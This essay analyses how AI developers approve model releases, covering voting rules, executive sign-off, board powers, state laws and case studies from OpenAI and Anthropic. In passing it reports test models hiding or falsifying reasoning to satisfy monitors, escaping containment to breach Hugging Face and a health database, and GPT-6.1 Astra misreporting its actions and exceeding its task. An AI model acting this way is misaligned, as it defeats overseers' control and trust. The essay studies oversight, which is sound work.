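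The main argument for insiders is that they know the systems best and that outsiders may lack access. Axon's outside board, however, asked engineers and product managers detailed questions and received detailed answers under limited confidentiality agreements. In 2019, the board found that Axon's disclosures were taking up too much of its meetings. But that access depended on Axon's cooperation, and two meetings a year would not be enough to assess a frontier model before several votes.

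Whether employees' better knowledge outweighs the pressure on them depends on the size of each effect. Suppose outsiders judge models slightly worse than employees, approving 75 percent of safe models and 35 percent of unsafe ones, but vote without fear. A committee of nine outsiders that needs six votes would then approve 83.4 percent of safe models and 5.4 percent of unsafe ones. The employees who give in to pressure one time in five would approve 95.8 percent of safe models, but also 15.1 percent of unsafe ones. A developer that considers a false approval much worse than a false refusal should prefer the outsiders in this example.

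A committee of employees and outsiders could use the employees' knowledge in discussion while giving the outsiders enough votes to stop a release. Outside evaluators embedded at the company could help the outside members examine the evidence. Those members would still need the right to question engineers without a manager present, and enough paid time to understand the answers.

A secret ballot is simpler than these other protections. It protects members who vote no, and it prevents management from checking whether a member who promised to vote yes did so. But secrecy is hard to maintain among nine people who have just debated the release at length. If members take turns stating their views first, as Axon's board did, everyone can guess most of the votes. Executives would therefore have to leave before the discussion, and the committee would have to report only whether the release passed,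 because a 9–0 tally reveals how everyone voted.

Anonymous objections would also be difficult to follow up. To fix the problem, the developer needs to know why members refused a model, but a detailed objection about virus design will point to the committee's only biologist. The chair could collect the reasons and present them as the committee's own. That would make it harder to prove who wrote them, although the biologist's colleagues would probably know.

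## Who answers for the decision

A secret ballot protects members who vote against a release, but makes it harder to find out who approved a release that goes wrong. A developer has to decide how much of the committee's work to record, who may read the record, and whether one named person must answer for the result. The developer can usually change those rules later.

### Seven votes or one name

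Suppose the committee releases Larch by seven votes to two, when six would have been enough, and attackers use the model to shut down a hospital network. Each of the seven can truthfully say that Larch would have been released without her vote. Had the vote been six to three, none of the six could say this, because any one of them could have stopped the release by voting against it.

In the earlier calculations with independent mistakes, about 83 percent of the unsafe models approved by a committee that needs six votes pass with exactly six, so members could rarely use the excuse that their own vote made no difference. If misleading tests make members judge one unsafe model in ten as if it were safe, the figure falls to about 32 percent. Most mistaken approvals then pass with more than six votes, and members can also say, with some justification, that everyone read the same bad report.

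The charter can state that every member who votes yes has approved the release, whatever the margin. It can also name the person responsible for the tests, since blaming the nine people who read the results for a flaw they could not see would achieve little.

If one executive decides instead, everyone knows whom to question after a failure, and she may study the file more carefully for that reason. But anyone who wants the release has only one person to persuade. An executive who judged models as well as a committee member would approve 30 percent of unsafe ones, about twice as many as the committee whose members gave in to pressure one time in five. If she gave in as often as they did, she would approve 44 percent.

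Knowing who decided is also of limited use if nobody can act on it. Staff cannot dismiss a chief executive who ignored their advice, so holding her to account falls to the directors, who have legal duties to the company.

### Approval plus a signature

A developer can require six committee votes and then the signature of a named executive, so that neither the committee nor the executive can release the model alone. Under Larch's charter, the executive receives the safety case, the result of the vote and any written objections. She then signs a short statement that she has read them and considers the residual risk acceptable, so she cannot later claim she was unaware of the risks or objections.

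The executive's signature improves accountability more than accuracy. If the executive judges models independently and as accurately as a committee member, the committee and executive together approve 0.8 percent of unsafe models and 73.1 percent of safe ones. Requiring a seventh committee vote instead of the signature lowers the first figure to 0.4 percent and raises the second to 73.8 percent.

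The arrangement can even make decisions worse if each side relies on the other. Members may let a doubtful model through because the executive will look at it again, and she may sign because six experts have already approved it. If this leads each member to approve 35 percent of unsafe models instead of 30 percent, and the executive signs everything, the company releases 5.4 percent of unsafe models, about twice as many as the committee would have approved if it had decided alone.

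No executive should be able to override the committee's vote, because the committee would then be advisory. A company that insists on an emergency override could at least require a separate document with the executive's name, her reasons and an expiry date.

Software could enforce the double approval. Anthropic (2026) describes plans it made in 2024 to require more than one person to authorise access to model weights. A release system could likewise stay locked until both the committee and the executive approved. This would stop a hurried launch, though whoever administers the system could presumably change the lock.

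### What to record and who may read it

Each way of holding the committee to account gives up some secrecy. The table sets out the exchange for a committee like Larch's.

| Means | What it reveals | What secrecy it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Which evidence persuaded the majority | Test methods and weak points in the safeguards |
| Recorded dissent | Which dangers management knew about before the launch | The objector's identity, if her subject gives it away |
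| Notice of an override to the board | That management went ahead despite a refusal | Little outside the company |
| Published vote counts | How divided the committee was | Every member's vote, if the result is unanimous |
| Later review | Whether the predictions in the file came true | Details of incidents and past misjudgements |
| Protected reporting | What the official record leaves out | Confidential material, shared with a director or an authority |

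Written reasons are more useful if many people can read them in full. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to sharing complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. In July, it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted version for the rest, because some material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. It also began requiring disclosure of each redaction in the public version. Two hundred readers are still far more than a committee of nine, and they can raise the alarm if the public version is misleading. But employees outside the group may not know what was redacted.

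A record of dissent is most useful if the executive receives it before she signs. The dissenter should be able to block any edit that softens it. Anthropic's February policy called for comments from "separate internal reviewers". By July the company promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback, which it might also use to improve the report. Using criticism to fix a draft is sensible, but directors should also see the original objection, or they may never learn how serious the problem was.

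If the board hears about an override only after the company has published a model's weights, it can do nothing about the release. Larch's charter therefore requires five working days' notice to the board before an override takes effect.

A company could delay publishing its vote counts, or publish only yearly totals, such as eight approvals, two of them by exactly six votes. This would show whether the committee was often divided without revealing the vote on a particular model. Companies with public shareholders may worry that even this would frighten investors. A little evidence suggests that caution need not frighten them. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company's shares were up 8 percent when it announced its six-week training delay. But a delay that a chief executive presents as prudence is easier to justify to investors than a six-to-three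 vote.

Disasters are too rare for later review to be a good test of a committee. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe and the committee approves ten models a year. With the accuracy assumed earlier, it would release an unsafe model about once in 33 years. The committee that gave in to pressure would do so about once in six years. Five years without a disaster would be unsurprising for either. Reviewers learn more from checking small predictions, such as how many attacks will get past Larch's filters in its first month.

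Such reviews can turn up problems that outsiders would have missed. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met, ahead of schedule, its goal of matching its outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic assessed itself in both cases. It also commissions a third-party review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

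Protected reporting is for cases in which the record itself is wrong. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a director must be among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These are good protections for a committee member who thinks someone hid a test result, but they would help her less if everyone had followed the rules and she had lost the vote.

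### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

All of these safeguards depend on rules the company can rewrite. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and explained why.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels. As its models became capable of more serious harm, Anthropic had to adopt the stricter protections of the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that if the company could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to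 train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

The pledge had some effect. To meet the third level, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it activated that level's protections in May 2025. It left the higher levels largely undefined, intending to specify them later.

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had added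 safeguards when the evidence was unclear, but it could not use that evidence to persuade governments and rivals to do the same.

Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had shifted towards competitiveness and growth and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. It said that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels, citing a report from RAND, a research institute, that describes the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

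Competition was the other reason. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

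Anthropic still promises to delay models that could dramatically speed up AI research in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. It makes no such promise if a less careful rival is close behind, which is when a pause would most hurt its competitive position. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It did so in November, though it was not required to.

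Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside Anthropic, answers that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The essay also concedes that readers could easily have mistaken the policy for a binding promise.

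The defence is right about the procedure, but that is little comfort to anyone who relied on the pledge. The pledge was supposed to restrain Anthropic when restraint became costly, and Anthropic withdrew it before then.

The board could change a voting rule in the same way. It could replace "six votes" with "the committee's advice" at one meeting, and under a procedure like Anthropic's, the public might not learn of the change until the day it took effect. Larch's charter requires six committee votes and 90 days' public notice for any change to the voting rule. The directors might still be able to repeal this protection along with everything else, but the notice period would give employees, customers and regulators time to object.

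A revision can also strengthen a policy. Anthropic published four more versions of its policy between April and July, and one of them gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

### What state laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It makes a large developer's published framework legally binding, though the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law counts as large.

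The other duties are mainly about disclosure. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke this. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

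Under these rules, neither a divided vote nor an override counts as an incident. A regulator might hear about a dangerous release only after it had hurt someone, even if three committee members had predicted the harm in writing.

Whistleblower protection partly fills this gap. It covers California-based employees who assess or manage risk, which would probably include most committee members. Employees with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk may report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. A broader provision protects any employee in California who reports a suspected breach of the law.

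A committee member's grounds for reporting a release depend largely on where the company has written down its voting rule. If the six-vote requirement is in the published framework, she can report a release with five votes as a clear violation. If it is only in an internal charter, she probably has to argue that the model itself is dangerous, a point on which her colleagues disagreed with her.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to California's law, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and write more detailed frameworks. They list no requirement in either law for a release committee, a vote or an independent audit. A developer in California must describe its dealings with third parties, but it can apparently comply by explaining that its chief executive decides on releases alone.

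The European Union's code of practice comes closer to regulating how a committee would work. Companies that sign it agree to let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep risk managers independent, and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. These commitments would support a member who votes no, but they give her vote no legal force.

### A promise the companies would not make under oath

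On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council questioned AI companies about safety while considering ten bills on AI. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked four companies under oath to promise not to release a model if it failed an internal test or an evaluation by a third party that the company had not chosen.

None of the answers ABC Color quotes is a plain yes. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said the company would not release models it did not consider safe. She added that outside parties and the American and British governments took part in its evaluations, and that it had delayed releases before and would do so again. Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company had worked on quantifying risk for four years and called the process intricate. Alice Friend of Google said the science was not yet rigorous enough to support precise probabilities for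 certain catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta described a safety system with several layers.

Under its answer, OpenAI could release a model that fails a test if it still considered the model safe. There can be good reasons to do so, since a safe model that takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has about a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. A company bound by Menin's promise would also have a reason to run fewer or easier tests. A workable promise would have to specify the tests, the passing scores and what happens after a disputed result. A committee vote could settle such disputes, and the public would then know whose approval OpenAI needed before saying it considered a model safe.

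The witnesses were also not the people who decide on releases, since final approval at Anthropic and OpenAI involves the chief executive. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, Dwyer runs policy development at OpenAI, and the other two work on policy. Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported that SpaceX, the parent of Musk's AI company, stayed away despite a subpoena and that the city was pursuing legal action.

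Dwyer did concede that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to ensure safety, and she said that OpenAI supported regulation of frontier models.

### Staff doubts in the press

Seven weeks later, employees' doubts about unreleased models became public without any vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, they said, the models had become difficult or even impossible to control, and some had hidden or falsified their reasoning to satisfy monitors.

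Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Employees said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This last point is a good argument for letting a committee vote on internal use as well as public release.

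It is hard to know how widespread these doubts are. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and some may not work at either company. The people most worried about a model are the most likely to speak to a reporter. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that Mills did not name the employees. A committee's vote would cover fewer people, but it would count both satisfied and alarmed members, all of whom would have read the same evidence.

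Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Speaking openly would be risky for them. Kodama and Chen list authorities and people inside the company, but not journalists, as recipients of protected reports in California, and they advise employees to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything.

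## When internal review held and when it did not

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a powerful model in 2026 after internal tests. Earlier reviews look weaker, and in 2022 a company reportedly skipped review. No account of these decisions includes a vote count, so readers can only guess what a supermajority rule would have changed. The answer depends mainly on whether the reviewers had any say in the decision and whether they disagreed.

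### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot on people in India. According to Fortune (2023), one user complained on Microsoft's support forum on November 23 that the chatbot had called him "irrelevant and doomed". It became notorious for similar outbursts three months later, when Microsoft added it to its Bing search engine for a wider group. Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test, according to Semafor.

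The dispute is about which model Microsoft tested in India and whether its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. By this account, the model was GPT-4, OpenAI advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval.

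In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's governance division, said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time that Microsoft denied this, but Madhyamam reports that the company later confirmed the test.

Microsoft writes that the two companies set up the joint board's review process in 2021 and used it on several models, including GPT-4. This could be true even if the India test went ahead without approval, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch in 2023 but after an early version reached Bing. Microsoft also writes that models needed a review before their "first release or downstream deployment", and someone at the company may have thought that a limited trial in one country was neither. A charter can prevent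 this misunderstanding by defining any use by people outside the company as a release.

At least one of OpenAI's directors seems to have learned of the test by chance. According to The New Yorker, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

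The directors also received wrong information about what the joint board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, but the directors had relied on him for the result.

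A stricter voting rule would have made no difference to the India test if Microsoft did not wait for approval. OpenAI's objection reportedly failed because Microsoft ran the test on its own search engine. To stop such a test, a committee would need some control over the model itself, such as a software lock that also covers partners' copies. It should also send its decisions straight to the directors, so that they do not depend on the chief executive's summary.

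### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024, but some of its staff thought the review was rushed. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post cited three anonymous sources who said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began, and testers finished in one week despite complaints from employees.

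OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was long enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing squeezed and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

He also said the team had prepared by holding practice runs and arranging for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he and company leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

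The one-week period applies only to the tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI also had more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries look for problems between early March and late June, so some of that work came after the launch. OpenAI initially held back some of the multimedia features, which may make this less careless than it sounds.

The Safety Advisory Group was warned that it would have little time to analyse the results. The Post did not report what the group recommended or whether its members disagreed. The group could only advise, so the decision belonged to OpenAI's leaders. Employees had expected the model to pass, and nobody in the report claimed that it was unsafe, so the case is evidence that the process was poor but not that an unsafe model was approved.

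Lack of time can cancel out the benefit of a supermajority. In the earlier calculations, each committee member approved 30 percent of unsafe models, and a committee that needed six votes out of nine approved 2.5 percent. Suppose hurried reading raises each member's rate to 40 percent. The committee then approves 9.9 percent of unsafe models, as many as a simple-majority committee would approve with enough time. Requiring a seventh vote would bring the committee's rate back to 2.5 percent, but it would also make the committee refuse many more safe models.

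A minimum reading period would deal with the problem more directly. The charter for Larch, the hypothetical model in earlier sections, gives members ten working days to read the file, twice as long as OpenAI spent on the tests. A committee with this kind of rule and a binding vote could have delayed GPT-4o without anyone having to argue that it was dangerous.

The fallback plan is worth copying because members can vote against a new model much more easily if the company can launch an older one the same day. But the plan would not have helped if the older model had the same flaw and the first round of tests had missed it.

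### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was very good at finding ways to exploit zero-day flaws, which are security holes that a program's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it to find and patch such flaws, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept from the public altogether.

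*“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October post on X in which Amodei described the timetable. Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months. He was replying to a critic and listing decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice. The federal government also intervened in June, so the timing of the wider release may not have been entirely Anthropic's choice.

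Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make release decisions, and no vote on Mythos is publicly known. Outsiders could check some of the evidence for restricting the model. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic's claims about its hacking ability because the company had found many real bugs and persuaded large technology and security firms to cooperate. He argued that the plan would have backfired quickly if the claims had been false.

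The evidence about the model's alignment was harder to check. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had run enough different tests to make a severe problem difficult to hide. But he argued that a model could pass all of them with fairly simple strategies if it learned these in training and nobody noticed. Anthropic had tested its methods on a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to see whether their tests can find it. Mowshowitz took the result as confirmation of his concern.

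Reviewers can also lose information when staff edit a report. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, told critics that his early drafts for the model's published safety report had been blunter about how inadequate the company's checks would be for superintelligent AI. He was not fully happy with the final wording and would have pushed for changes given more time. A committee that saw only the finished report would not have known how worried he was.

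A supermajority rule might have mattered in June, when Anthropic had to judge whether the new safeguards were strong enough for general release. If only five of nine committee members had thought they were, a six-vote rule would have kept the model restricted for longer.

In April, the same rule could have done harm. If four members had feared theft or misuse of the model and voted against any access, they could have blocked Project Glasswing, and defenders would have lost their already short head start. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was only eight months after Anthropic first had a model of this class. A committee could reduce this risk by requiring fewer votes for restricted defensive use than for general release.

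### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had launched the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month.

The new model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which relies largely on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that the model did not always accurately report what it had done. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission and tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways.

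NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers noticed these problems during testing. The model had also improved in some ways, and was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Jain explained the decision to reporters, but the press accounts do not identify who made it, which two evaluations the model did badly on, or what score would have been good enough.

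It is also unclear whether the decision is permanent. Some reports said the release was cancelled, but OpenAI wrote in November that it was holding the model back, which would allow a later release if further training fixes the problems.

Comparing a model with its predecessor gives reviewers a more definite question than whether a risk is "acceptable". But the comparison is only useful if the predecessor was safe enough to release. Standards could also slip if a company accepts a series of models that are each slightly worse than the last.

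The reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra do not fit neatly into the three areas that OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* prioritised. A committee whose charter covered only those areas might have had no valid grounds to block the release, even if every member opposed it.

The reports don't indicate that the staff were divided. If most of them thought the model fell short, any voting rule would have given the same result. A six-vote rule would have stopped the launch if only a bare majority had wanted to release the model. But OpenAI's leaders held it back without such a rule, and a charter should leave executives free to be stricter than the committee.

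The decision may also have hurt OpenAI less than it appears. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the previous week and was preparing more. It still had new products to offer developers at the conference. Cancelling its only new model of the year would have been a harder test of its internal review.

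### When the test itself causes harm

A committee that votes only on public releases cannot prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face. Another OpenAI model, which Rai says was also experimental, gained access to an Australian health system database.

Moving the vote earlier only partly solves this problem. A committee needs to know what a model can do before it can decide whether employees may use it, and the developer has to run dangerous tests to find out. Someone therefore has to approve the test environment before the committee has the evidence it would normally want.

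A full committee could not review every test this way. If a company ran 300 risky evaluations a year and nine members spent two hours on each, the reviews would take 5,400 hours a year, or nearly three people's full working time. The committee could instead approve a standard test environment by supermajority and have two security specialists check each test against it, though all nine members might still trust the same faulty barrier.

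OpenAI changed several parts of its review after the breach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early August the company announced it was delaying GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security. Anthropic, which had just disclosed its own incident, called for shared standards on how developers build and secure test environments. A committee could then check a test against those standards rather than rely only on its colleagues' opinions.

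Despite the new measures, a model got past OpenAI's network restrictions on September 20, which led to the company's 11-day halt. During the halt, on the day it confirmed the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

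Requiring a safety case during training would add a checkpoint much earlier than a release vote, but it would be weaker than requiring approval. OpenAI would still have to decide who can reject an inadequate safety case and whether training must stop while reviewers read it.

OpenAI requires a review before internal use, which matters because employees can give a model access to the wider internet, internal messages, company code and other infrastructure, as IT之家 reported in November. A model with that much access could do serious damage even if it is never released.

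OpenAI also brought in assessors from four outside organisations that month. According to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes, their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, stages that a release vote would miss. Critics think the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

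### The decisions nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to how often internal review works. The public heard about the two early ones because insiders talked to reporters. Anthropic and OpenAI explained the two restrained decisions of 2026 themselves, and both could expect credit for them. When a committee approves a doubtful model and nothing goes wrong, the company and its staff may have little reason to mention it.

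Suppose a company approves 36 models for release in a year and refuses four. If the public learns how it reached only two of the approvals and two of the refusals, the company might appear to refuse half of its models rather than one in ten.

Bad news also takes longer to come out. Kokotajlo's allegation about the India test appeared about a year and a half after the first known user complaint, and the Post's report on GPT-4o came two months after the launch. The 2026 decisions may look better partly because critics inside the companies have not yet given their accounts.

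By mid-September, OpenAI had a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting model behaviour that it considers unexpected or concerning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). The process should bring more incidents to light, but because it covers model behaviour, it would not necessarily reveal that reviewers had been divided or that an executive had ignored them.

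Even a written record of a vote can be disputed. Mowshowitz quotes another passage from The New Yorker in which Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, objected to the company's move to a new corporate structure because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might invite an investigation, and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI responded that several employees remembered him abstaining, and it provided the minutes.

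If a release committee counts only votes for and against, recording a vote against as an abstention could turn a refusal into an approval. Each member should therefore sign the tally before anyone acts on it.

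## Approval by the board of directors

A company's directors can refuse a release with more authority than a staff committee, because they can give the chief executive orders and dismiss him if he ignores them. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. A staff committee has only the powers that directors or management delegate to it.

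Directors also owe legal duties of loyalty and care. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, expert witness Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important responsibility of a board, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, reported that Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Sam Altman had released a GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct. His answer was an opinion about an allegation, not evidence that it happened.

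Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company affects. They can therefore turn down a profitable release without breaching their duty to shareholders. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders, or align their incentives with the public's.

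Directors usually lack time, technical knowledge and information of their own. In October 2026, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan presumably knows how to weigh evidence about the safety of a new drug, but both men would probably need staff to tell them whether a test of a model's honesty had worked. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors its models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Part-time directors will almost certainly have too little time for this work, since even full-time staff may not have enough.

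### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Stokel-Walker recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, prompted Altman's dismissal, though people still disagree about what happened. The episode still showed the limits of a board's legal authority. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because the company depended on people who would not accept it.

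Staff and investors would have much less to lose from a veto over one release than from the removal of a chief executive. The chief executive would keep his job, and the company might lose only a few weeks of revenue. Such a veto would therefore probably be harder for a company to defeat than the events of 2023 suggest. Directors may still have learned from those events to avoid a fight over an important product, and a chief executive whose staff would leave with him has bargaining power even if he never threatens to go. Directors would be in a stronger position if a staff committee had already voted against the release, since some of the employees who knew the model best would then be on their side.

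### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, with Altman as a member. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that he left the same year, which observers saw as a way to make the committee more independent. Zico Kolter leads the committee. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and is better equipped than most directors to question a safety report. In November 2025, the committee had three other members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command.

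The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the committee part of the nonprofit and confirms that it can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

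That last power is unusually broad, since it would have let Kolter's committee stop a model like GPT-6.1 Astra without showing that the model's problems fell within OpenAI's framework.

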